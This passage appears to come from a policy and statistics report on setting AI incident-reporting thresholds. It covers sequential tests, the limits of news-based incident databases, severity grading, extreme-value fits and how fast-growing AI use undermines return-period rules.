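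One version places imaginary bets against the claim that the group's factor is no higher than β. The stake grows when a report comes from the group and shrinks when it doesn't. The test flags the group if the stake reaches 290 times its starting value. If the claim is true, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 10%, however long the test runs. By comparison, the control chart that averages one false alarm every ten years has about a 62% chance of at least one in its first decade.

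Dai and colleagues applied the test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. But the researchers already knew about the risk when they chose to study myocarditis, so the test would not have found the problem until something else had drawn attention to myocarditis.

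The second example used American mortgage decisions from 2019, with simulated complaints from rejected applicants and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who was most likely to complain. With β at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. A regulator can therefore detect small differences between groups only by accepting a low β, which also makes it easier to flag a group that simply complains more.

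Suppose a group's reporting rate is at least β times the average. If the group reports at most b times as often as average for the same amount of harm, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The reports alone aren't enough to determine b, so it has to be assumed or estimated from other data.

### Who sets the baseline?

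The most practical objection to rate alarms is that AI harms have no agreed baseline. Gomez and colleagues accept that many harms have too few recorded incidents to establish one, and that regulators would need years of consistent data, probably from several developers.

For chatbots, though, the difficulty is inconsistent measurement more than a lack of cases. If a developer counts 500,000 users a week with some warning sign, random variation between two weeks would usually be below 0.4%. Almost any real change would be statistically significant, including one caused only by an update to the detection software. A rule for such large counts should require a meaningful change, such as 20%, and should require developers to run the old and new detection methods side by side when they switch.

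A second objection is that developers hold the data. Outsiders can collect complaints, but they cannot see how many conversations went badly without one, and even the test for affected groups requires knowing each group's share of users. This supports a legal duty to provide regular counts, with outside checks. Under a voluntary system, each company could stop publishing when its figures got worse.

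Another risk is that developers set their own tolerances. The EU's medical device rule lets manufacturers choose the expected frequency and the method, but it reduces this risk by making them choose in advance and allowing the authorities to make their own assessments. An AI regulator could go further by setting the false-alarm rate, for example at one false alarm in ten years, and having every developer calculate its alarm level in the same way.

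A common formula would still favour the developers with the worst records. At a ten-year standard, the alarm would be set at 10 reports a month for a developer that averages 4, and at 16 for one that averages 8. A shared ceiling per million users would remove this advantage. It would also in effect be a fixed-severity threshold, applied to a rate instead of a single event, and legislators would have to justify the number.

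Rate alarms are least useful for catastrophes that have never happened. If the usual rate is zero, a single case is abnormal, so the alarm works like the WHO's rule for smallpox. The alarm for a first AI catastrophe would come only after the harm.

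## Whether AI incident records can support a return period

A regulator could in principle set a return-period threshold even for disasters that have never happened, by extrapolating from a curve fitted to smaller incidents. The regulator would need a record that includes nearly all the smaller incidents, lists the deaths or dollar losses from each, and covers enough time to fit the curve. Public records of AI incidents meet none of these requirements, and mandatory reporting would fix only some of the problems.

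### Two databases built from news reports

Mengesha and colleagues report that in mid-2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a newer figure of 1,600 for the database. The database and the monitor probably draw on much the same news coverage but process it differently.

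The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had come across an article. Editors decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit months after a death can create a second incident record.

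Counting matches in the monitor can greatly inflate the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, three cases remained. A regulator that used 77 as the yearly rate would have overestimated it by a factor of about 26.

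Both databases also miss most harm of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million such conversations with chatbots in 2025, while the AI Incident Database's entries covered at most 110,025. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. From 2024 to 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number covered by the database rose from 2 to at least 10,014. Two entries that each summarized many conversations account for nearly all of the database's increase.

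An incident has to pass six filters to enter a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognize that AI was involved, a record must survive, somebody must report it, the report must reach the database, and it must fit the database's definition. If 80% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, the database would contain about 26% of all incidents (0.8^6).

### Driverless cars in the news and in official records

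California offers a rare chance to check a news-based record against an official one. Companies that test driverless cars on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year, and they face penalties if they don't. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the length as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.)

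The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months, the correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

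They also used their six-phase rules to classify each month twice, once from each record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and the state's record was never in that phase. The two records could have agreed in at most 46% of months.

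An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts found five in the state's record and three in the database, with only two dates in common. The database missed shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. Abraham and colleagues tentatively link these to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of the driverless-taxi company Cruise.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles, calculated from the mileage reports, appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant. If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would have appeared by chance 27% of the time.

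A regulator could not estimate the yearly rate of collisions, λ, from the news-based database. But the two records cover different events, since the database includes near misses, some incidents in other states, and Teslas with a human supervising, while the state's record covers only California's testing programme. Abraham and colleagues also compared collisions of all severities, whereas a return-period threshold depends most on severe ones. When they read the database's reports instead of counting them, they could identify Cruise's launch in California in 2022 and the October 2023 incident that led to its withdrawal. The database may therefore capture the most important events even if it counts ordinary ones poorly.

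### Are severe incidents recorded more completely?

If news reports covered every severe incident, a return-period rule could still work with many minor ones missing. The regulator would raise its base level until the record above it was complete. In the invented loss record, with a shape parameter ξ of 0.8, about 0.9 incidents a year cost more than $100 million. Recording only those would leave the ten-year level unchanged, but the regulator would need about 34 years to collect 30 incidents, instead of five years at the original base level of $10 million.

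If the regulator kept the lower base level and many smaller incidents were missing, large losses would make up too much of the record, and the tail would look heavier than it is. The estimated yearly rate would also be too low, and the two errors would partly cancel out.

Whether an incident enters a database seems to depend more on its visibility than its severity. Mengesha and colleagues judge that databases are most likely to include incidents that are sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI, and reported in English, such as a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates. A credit-scoring model that penalizes whole districts in a country where few people speak English may never be recorded, even if its total harm is much larger. Governments may also suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, and these incidents could be among the most severe.

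Nobody appears to have measured how completeness changes with severity. One way would be to check whether each California collision that injured someone appears in the AI Incident Database. The monthly totals that Abraham and colleagues compared cannot show this relationship.

If companies had a legal duty to report, incident records would no longer depend on news coverage, but companies can report only what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

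The severity of an incident also depends on where editors draw its boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm was introduced. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because the authorities took many of the families' children into care. Editors could record one incident or a separate incident for each family.

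The choice of what to count as one incident can affect a return period more than any statistical method. Suppose a faulty algorithm costs each of 20,000 families $10,000. If the regulator counts this as one incident, the $200 million loss ranks near the top of its record, but if it counts each family separately, it records none of the loss because every incident is far below the $10 million base level.

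### Grades instead of amounts

News reports often give no figure for the harm, so the MIT AI Incident Tracker grades the harm from each incident in the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 10, 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident had grades from 0 to 5 for direct, indirect and inferred harm in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, making 30 grades per incident. The scale has since changed, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes 13 categories with five levels.

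A language model assigns the grades. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article reporting this has not yet been published.

The grades only rank incidents by severity. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the gap between grades 4 and 5 may be much larger than the gap between grades 1 and 2. A Pareto tail describes how quickly incidents become rarer as losses double or grow tenfold, so nobody can fit one to ranks alone.

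Some categories are more informative because they include numerical ranges. For example, MIT FutureTech surveyed experts using a version of the scale with ranges for deaths and money.

| Level | Deaths | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | None, but moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
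| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more |

These ranges are too wide for applying California's law. Incidents with 20 and 60 deaths would both be level 3, although only the second exceeds the law's threshold of 50. The scale also has no level for a loss of 50 billion dollars.

Statisticians can fit a Pareto tail to counts within ranges, but ranges this wide require a lot of data. If losses above $1 million followed a strict Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.8, only one in 316 would exceed $100 million (100^(1/0.8) ≈ 316). If ξ were 0.5, the share would be one in 10,000. A record of a few hundred such losses would usually have one or none above $100 million, which is too few to estimate ξ with any precision.

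The grades may also be unreliable. Giudici and colleagues report that ten incidents had a grade of 5 for direct financial harm. If the tracker used the ranges in the table, each of those incidents would have cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker's ranges are lower or some of the grades are too high.

### What ranks can show

Giudici and colleagues use methods that do not treat severity grades as amounts. One measures how strongly the incidents in a category tend towards the higher grades. For direct harm, malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and environmental harm lowest, at 0.250. This measure can show which kinds of harm tend to receive severe grades, and a regulator could repeat it each year to see whether the grades were rising.

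Giudici and colleagues' main method uses a Lorenz zonoid, a multidimensional version of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. They count the incidents at each grade from 1 to 5 for direct, indirect and inferred harm, and calculate how unevenly the counts are spread across the grades. Environmental harm has the highest score on this index, 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, 0.359. They suggest that the highest-scoring categories may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities for reducing harm.

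That suggestion is misleading. Environmental harm tops the ranking because nearly every incident did negligible environmental harm or none. If all 1,498 incidents had a grade of 1 for all three types of environmental harm, the index would be 4√3/15, or 0.462, which is almost exactly what environmental harm scores. Its grades also lean the least towards the severe end. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a high index does not by itself mean that a harm is more severe or more common.

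A regulator could still use grades to calculate a simple return period without fitting a Pareto distribution. If incidents of grade 4 or above happened five times in ten years, their return period would be about two years. But this method works only for grades that have already occurred, and the regulator cannot use it to estimate the dollar loss expected once in 20 years.

### How many incidents a fit needs

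Suppose now that a regulator had a complete record with every loss in dollars. The shape parameter would still be uncertain, because a small sample contains few large losses. With the usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, the standard error of ξ is approximately

(1 + ξ)/√k

where k is the number of incidents above the base level. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimate, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side.

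After five years at six incidents a year, the regulator in the invented example would have 30 incidents. If it estimated ξ at 0.8, the standard error would be 1.8/√30, or 0.33, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.16 to 1.44. At the lower end of that interval, extreme losses would be only a little more common than under an exponential curve, while at any value above 1 the average loss would be infinite.

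To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the regulator would need (1.8/0.1)² = 324 incidents. At six a year, that would take 54 years.

The table shows how this affects the threshold. The intervals for the return levels are approximate and also allow for errors in the scale and the yearly rate.

| Length of record | 95% interval for ξ | Six-month level | Ten-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 30 incidents | 0.16 to 1.44 | $27 million to $85 million | $125 million to $3.5 billion |
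| 54 years, 324 incidents | 0.60 to 1.00 | $38 million to $54 million | $390 million to $1.1 billion |

After five years, the regulator could not tell whether its ten-year threshold should be an eighth of California's $1 billion figure or more than three times that figure. It could estimate the six-month threshold much more precisely, because about ten of the 30 recorded losses would exceed it. A few years of good reporting can therefore support a return period of six months or a year, but not ten years.

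Regulators could shorten the wait by combining their records. Ten countries with six incidents a year each would record 324 in less than six years. They could estimate one shared ξ while each used its own yearly rate. This would work only if losses had the same tail shape in every country and no single faulty model had caused many of the incidents at once.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

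The record can only set an upper limit on the rate of events that have never occurred. If a catastrophe happens at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n years without a catastrophe, a statistician can use this "rule of three" to rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

About four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If no AI catastrophe of some defined size has happened in that time, the rule of three excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/4, or 0.75 a year. A catastrophe every 16 months on average would still be consistent with the record. To show with the same confidence that the return period was at least 100 years, the record would need to cover 300 years without a catastrophe.

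Counting developers separately does not lower the limit on the overall rate of catastrophes. Twenty developers over four years provide 80 developer-years, which would limit the rate for each developer to 3/80 a year, or about one catastrophe every 27 years. But the limit for all 20 together is still 20 × 3/80 = 0.75 catastrophes a year.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, so four quiet years with older models provide even less reassurance about newer ones that can do more damage.

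### What terrorism suggests about the tail

When a field has little data, statisticians can look to a similar field with more, such as terrorism, which has a long record of deliberate harm measured in people killed and injured. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young (2018) analysed 7,088 attacks between 1968 and 2004 that killed or injured at least one person. They found that, above a minimum size, the probability of an attack with exactly x victims falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), with α close to 2.

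This α is a density exponent, meaning that it describes attacks of one particular size. A reporting threshold concerns attacks of at least a given size, so a statistician must add up the probabilities of all the larger ones. That reduces the exponent by one:

Pr(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−(α − 1))

The tail exponent, α − 1, is therefore about 1, and so is its reciprocal, the shape parameter ξ. Attacks with at least 1,000 victims would be about a tenth as common as attacks with at least 100. Mistaking the density exponent, α, for the tail exponent would make the larger attacks seem only a hundredth as common and would put ξ at 0.5.

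In the invented casualty record, the ten-year level was about 23 people with ξ at 0.5. With ξ at 1, it would be 2 + 3 × (20 − 1), or 59 people. That difference is large enough to matter for a law, since California's figure of 50 lies between the two levels.

Clauset and Young estimated α at 1.71 for attacks in the G7 countries (a ξ of about 1.4) and 2.5 for attacks elsewhere (a ξ of about 0.67). The estimate of α for deaths changed little over time, from 1.92 before 1998 to 2.00 afterwards, even though recorded attacks became much more frequent. If AI harms behaved similarly, old incidents could still help estimate the shape of the tail after they had become too dated to help estimate the rate.

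There is little evidence that AI harms behave like terrorist attacks. Terrorism is at best comparable to the deliberate misuse of AI, and even within terrorism the type of weapon matters. Chemical and biological attacks made up 0.4% of all attacks but averaged about 199 victims, compared with 20 for explosives and 2 for knives. Clauset and Young also left open whether another heavy-tailed curve would fit better than a power law. Under one such curve, the stretched exponential, the very largest attacks would be rarer.

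### Asking experts

A regulator can also ask experts to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

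A 10% chance over five years corresponds to a return period of about 47 years for a single risk, if the rate is constant. The return period for all 18 risks can't be calculated from their individual probabilities alone, because it also depends on how the risks are connected. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, and the return period would be about 2.6 years. If all 18 could happen only together, for example because one loss of control caused all of them, the return period would still be about 47 years.

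The record so far is also too short to establish a return period. Even if a catastrophe occurred every 2.6 years on average, there would be a 22% chance of four years passing without one.

A reporting threshold also needs estimates of harm from single incidents, which the survey question did not specify. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm that each risk might cause over five years, so an expert could have counted a million deaths spread over many incidents. A regulator could adapt the question, for example by asking how many single incidents with more than 50 casualties to expect in the next five years. The results could help it choose a provisional threshold, but experts would have little past data to calibrate their answers against.

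### Scenario models

A scenario model breaks a disaster into steps, then estimates how often the first step happens and how likely each later step is. In an invented example, criminals try to steal model weights 50 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, 10% of thefts lead to a serious attack, and 5% of those attacks cause more than 50 casualties. The yearly rate is 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one such disaster every 200 years on average.

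Evidence can improve the model's estimate for each step separately. Within a few years, a regulator might learn from mandatory reports how many thefts were attempted, long before it had any record of disasters. The regulator could also use the model to identify which safeguard would reduce the risk most.

However, errors in the three percentages multiply. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true return period could be anywhere from about 7 to 5,400 years. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, the plausible range would be about 30 to 1,340 years. A model also leaves out any route to disaster that its designers did not think of.

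Incident records can help identify the steps that could lead to a disaster. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by the engineer Simon Mylius that uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine. The tree shows how a disaster could happen, but not how often. Sidhu and colleagues list adapting forecasting methods from other safety-critical fields as an open problem.

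### Forecasting rare model outputs

Developers can measure one part of the chain directly, because they can test a model as often as they like. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested.

In a simple test, evaluators ask a model a few thousand questions and count the dangerous answers, which may be zero. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each question will produce a dangerous answer, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probabilities in the sample rise predictably as the number of questions grows, so the researchers can extend the trend to a much larger number. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

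Testing a model with sample queries avoids two of the problems with incident records. The sample can be as large as the developer's budget allows, and the developer can repeat the test for each new model instead of relying on the history of older ones. But the results apply only if real queries resemble the test queries, and people trying to misuse a model will look for questions the testers did not ask.

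The forecast also predicts dangerous outputs rather than harm. Suppose it predicts one dangerous answer in 10 billion queries, and users send a billion queries a day. The model would then give such an answer about every ten days. The return period for serious incidents would be about 2.7 years if one in 100 of those answers led to one, and about 270 years if one in 10,000 did. Testing the model alone cannot show which rate is right, because the rate depends on what people do with the answers.

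## What changing frequencies do to a return period

A return period calculated from even a complete record of AI incidents can guide a reporting rule only if the coming years resemble the years on record. Emil Gumbel, a pioneer of extreme value statistics, stated this condition for rivers in 1941, in a passage that Chance's *Quantifying the Risk of Extreme Events Under Climate Change* quotes. He required no systematic change of climate and no important change in the river basin during the years observed or the years forecast. AI does not meet the equivalent condition, because its use has grown many times over within the few years on record.

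### Use, harm per use and reporting

The number of incidents in a record is the product of three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share reported

A return period depends on the true number of incidents a year, which is the product of the first two factors. The third should not affect the return period, but a regulator who sees only the record can easily mistake better reporting for more harm. Suppose use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of incidents that people report doubles from 20% to 40%. The number of recorded incidents would then triple, while the true number would grow by half.

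Exposure has changed most visibly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to OpenAI figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). If the harm per user had stayed constant, a harm with a 100-year return period in 2023 would have had one of about eight years by 2026. The number of users more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and then grew by half in the following year, so even a regulator who knew the first growth rate could have badly misjudged the second.

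Users are only one possible measure of exposure. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded the figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for 2023 and October 2025. By those figures, the number of developers doubled, the number of weekly ChatGPT users rose eightfold, and the text processed through OpenAI's API rose thirtyfold, from 200 million to 6 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute. If incidents had risen tenfold over the same period, the incident rate would have risen fivefold per developer and by a quarter per user, but fallen by two-thirds per token.

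Token and user counts have continued to diverge. By the time ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported a flow of more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so tokens had grown by at least 150% while users had grown by about 12%. Companies also choose which measure to publish. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had passed 1 billion "active users", which may not mean the same as weekly users of ChatGPT.

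California's driverless cars are the best available example of harm per use. From December 2020 to November 2024, their incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall by about 1.1, though this change could easily be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues still take the fall to suggest that the number of incidents is explained by growth in driving rather than worsening safety.

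This reading is plausible, but the incident count comes from news reports. If journalists lost interest in minor collisions as driverless cars became familiar, the recorded rate per mile would fall even if the cars were no safer. Dividing by miles driven corrects for exposure, but it doesn't separate changes in the risk of a collision from changes in the chance that a collision is reported.

The share reported can change faster than either of the others. By Mengesha and colleagues' figures, two summary entries raised the database's coverage of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm from fewer than one in a million in 2024 to at least one in 400 in 2025. New laws will cause similar jumps. When New York's reporting duty begins in January 2027, a regulator there will probably receive reports of events that would previously have gone unrecorded, so the first year's increase will be weak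 evidence of whether AI has become more harmful.

### When the rate keeps doubling

An event with a constant rate of 1% a year has a return period of 100 years. That number is one divided by the current rate, the time until the expected number of events reaches one, and the average wait for the next event. Once the rate changes, these three numbers differ.

Suppose the rate is 1% a year today and doubles every year. The expected number of events over the next t years is then

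N(t) = 0.01 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. N(t) reaches one after about 6.1 years. To find the average wait, a statistician first calculates the chance that no event has happened by time t, which is e^(−N(t)). The average wait is the area under that curve, here about 5.4 years. One divided by the current rate is still 100 years.

If the rate halves every year instead, the expected number of events over all future time is 0.0144. The event has a 98.6% chance of never happening, so the average wait is infinite.

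| | Constant rate | Rate doubles yearly | Rate halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One divided by today's rate | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| Time until one event is expected | 100 years | 6.1 years | never |
| Average wait | 100 years | 5.4 years | infinite |
| Chance within ten years | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 1.4% |

*Convex Environmental Contours for Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) points out that a return period, measured as the average wait for an event, is infinite whenever there is some chance that the event will never happen, even if it is likely to happen soon. For example, an event whose rate starts at one a year and halves every year has a 51% chance of happening in the first year and a 24% chance of never happening. A rule based on the average wait would classify this event as rarer than a 1,000-year flood.

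The average wait also depends on the year from which it is measured. *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion* (Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier, 2025) gives formulas for the average wait that take the starting year as an input. In the doubling example, the average wait is 5.4 years measured from today, but 4.5 years measured from a year from now.

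They also compare measuring the wait in continuous time and in whole years, and conclude that a 1949 formula for converting one into the other remains valid when the rate changes. The formula is a very good approximation in the doubling example, giving 5.90 whole years where a direct calculation gives 5.88, a difference too small to matter for a reporting rule. The gap between 100 years and 5.4 years is large enough to matter, so a law that mentioned a "100-year incident" would have to specify which definition it meant and from what date.

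### The design life level

Hydrologists have proposed several replacements for the return period under a changing climate. One is based on the expected number of exceedances. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021) applies it to wind speeds, defining the 50-year return level as the speed for which the expected number of exceedances over the next 50 years is one, allowing for the changing climate in each year.

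Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, object that this definition fixes the risk at a level nobody chose. If the expected number of exceedances is one, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, whatever the period's length. That risk may be acceptable for flooding in a car park but not for a dike that protects a city.

They also reject the average wait, partly because it depends on what happens long after the structure is out of use. In their hypothetical example of a dike, water levels rise slightly each year. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the rise continues indefinitely but 788 years if it stops in 2064, even though what happens after 2064 is irrelevant to the design of a dike meant to last only until then.

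They propose the design life level. The engineer chooses a span of years and an acceptable probability, then calculates the level that has only that probability of being exceeded during the span. For the dike, the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded at least once between 2015 and 2064 is 11.5 metres. An engineer who assumed that 2015 conditions would last would get 10.9 metres, which is too low.

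Engineers can convert an existing standard into this form. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026) does so for wind farms off the French coast. A turbine with a constant 1% yearly chance of failure has a 74% chance of surviving 30 years (0.99^30). The method finds the wave conditions that give the same 74% chance over the actual 30 years as the climate changes. This also makes the risk over the whole period explicit. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) cites criticism that the language of return periods can obscure that risk.

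A regulator could do the same for AI losses. The invented loss record had 6 incidents a year above 10 million dollars, a shape parameter ξ of 0.8, and a ten-year level of 646 million dollars. If the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one loss above that level in three years is 26%. If the regulator instead forecasts 6, 12 and 24 incidents for the next three years, the level with a 26% chance of being exceeded rises to about 1.29 billion dollars, twice the original.

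If a legislature used the design life level directly as a reporting threshold, the level would have the opposite effect from the one Rootzén and Katz intended. A higher design level makes a dike more protective, but a higher reporting threshold means that the regulator hears about fewer incidents.

Fixing the level and calculating the probability of exceeding it is more useful than fixing the probability and calculating the level. Rootzén and Katz call a chart of such yearly probabilities a "risk plot". In their example from Fort Collins, Colorado, the chance that the temperature stays above 24°F for an entire winter was negligible for 2021 but 2.1% for 2100. In the AI example, the forecast growth would raise the chance of at least one loss above $646 million in three years from 26% to 50%. A legislature could use that figure to decide whether to give the regulator more staff, without changing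 what developers must report.

### Refitting the invented record

A return-period rule usually requires the regulator to recalculate the threshold as new incidents occur. If incidents become more frequent, the threshold rises. Suppose the number of recorded incidents in the invented example doubles each year for three years, while the distribution of their sizes stays the same.

| Year | Incidents above $10 million | Ten-year level | Average time between $1 billion losses |
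|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $646 million | 17 years |
| 1 | 12 | $1.14 billion | 8.5 years |
| 2 | 24 | $1.99 billion | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 48 | $3.48 billion | 2.1 years |

Each doubling of the rate multiplies the threshold by roughly 2^0.8, or 1.74. A developer would have to report a loss of 1 billion dollars in year 0 but not by year 1, because the threshold would have risen above that figure. By year 3, such losses would be happening about every two years, but the regulator would learn only of losses above 3.48 billion dollars.

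The rule would still work as the legislature intended. It was meant to produce about one report per decade, and a loss that happens every two years is no longer rare. If an emergency office can handle only a few cases, raising the threshold when harm increases is a form of triage. But an authority that wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous would lose its reports just when they became most informative. A company could also truthfully say that none of its billion-dollar losses had been "severe" under the law.

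In practice, the threshold would lag behind the rise in incidents, because a regulator usually averages several years of data to get enough of them. With yearly counts of 6, 6, 12, 24 and 48, the five-year average is 19.2, and the calculated ten-year level is 1.66 billion dollars. At the latest rate of 48 a year, a loss above that level would happen about every four years. The regulator would receive two and a half times as many reports as the legislature had planned for, but would miss nearly half of the billion-dollar losses.

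The threshold also falls when incidents become less frequent. If incidents fell from 6 to 3 a year, the ten-year level would fall to $365 million. This is an advantage because the regulator would still receive cases to learn from as the industry became safer. With a fixed threshold, reports from a very safe industry might stop altogether.

Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem when harm increases, because more incidents pass them every year. In the invented record, about 0.9 incidents a year would initially exceed 100 million dollars. After three doublings there would be 7 a year, and after six there would be 57. An office staffed to investigate two a year would soon fall behind. Inflation would add to the number, since a dollar threshold loses half its real value in about 24 years at 3% inflation.

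A threshold that produces too many reports is easier to correct than one that produces too few, because the regulator can see its workload growing and can ask for more staff or a higher threshold. If a recalculated threshold rises too far, the regulator has no comparable warning, because incidents below the threshold go unreported.

### Is stationarity dead?

Hydrologists have long argued over whether to build a trend into a return period. In 2008 Milly and colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". They argued that climate change had undermined the assumption that the future would vary within the same limits as the past, and that water managers should stop relying on it by default. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 that stationarity is "immortal". The dispute is still unsettled, and *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends* (Calvani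 and Perona, 2026) begins with both slogans.

Those who defend stationary models accept that rivers change, but they are concerned about what a statistician can learn from a short record. Serinaldi and Kilsby argued in 2015 that a trend model adds uncertainty, because the statistician must choose the trend's form as well as estimate its size. Unless a well-understood cause is driving the change, the trend can add more error than it removes. A temporary swing can also look like a lasting trend. Calvani and Perona illustrate this with a simulated river whose long-term behaviour is constant but whose flow drifts in one direction for many years.

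Rootzén and Katz take the other side of the argument but also acknowledge that different trends may be almost indistinguishable in the available data and still lead to very different futures.

A regulator would face this problem after a few years of AI reports. Suppose it recorded 6, 12 and 24 incidents in its first three years. The counts double each year, but a straight line through them gives 5, 14 and 23, which fits about as well given random variation. Growth might also have stopped at 24. The table shows what each assumption implies five years later.

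| Assumed pattern after year 3 | Incidents in year 8 | Ten-year level in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops | 24 | $2.0 billion |
| Growth continues in a straight line | 68 | $4.6 billion |
| The number doubles every year | 768 | $32 billion |

Even if the regulator knew that growth was exponential, it could not estimate its speed well. With counts of 6, 12 and 24, assumed to be Poisson, the 95% interval for yearly growth runs from about 32% to 200%. The uncertainty in the shape parameter ξ, already large with a constant rate, would add to this.

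Ignoring the trend is no safer. The three counts average 14 incidents a year, which gives a ten-year level of 1.29 billion dollars. If the number of incidents stayed at 24 a year, losses above that level would occur every 5.8 years on average. If the number kept doubling, such losses would soon occur several times a year.

Both sides of the dispute are arguing about changes that are slow by AI standards. In a hypothetical example from Rootzén and Katz, a flood's return period falls from 100 years in 2015 to 90 years in 2065 and 70 years in 2100. Calvani and Perona define a "weakly" non-stationary process as one whose return period changes by no more than a set amount over a given time. For such processes, they found that the simple constant-rate formula was off by only about 5% in the best cases they tested. The billion-dollar loss in the invented record would not count as weakly non-stationary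 under any reasonable limit, because its return period halves in a single year.

For AI, the answer probably differs for each factor in the formula. Growth in use has a known cause, companies measure it, and it has been far too large to be random, so it seems to meet even the critics' standard for including a trend. A trend in harm per use is harder to establish. Four years of mileage data were not enough to show whether driverless cars were becoming safer per mile, and most AI products have no mandatory measure of use. A regulator would therefore have good grounds to adjust for use, but much weaker grounds to project a trend in harm per use.

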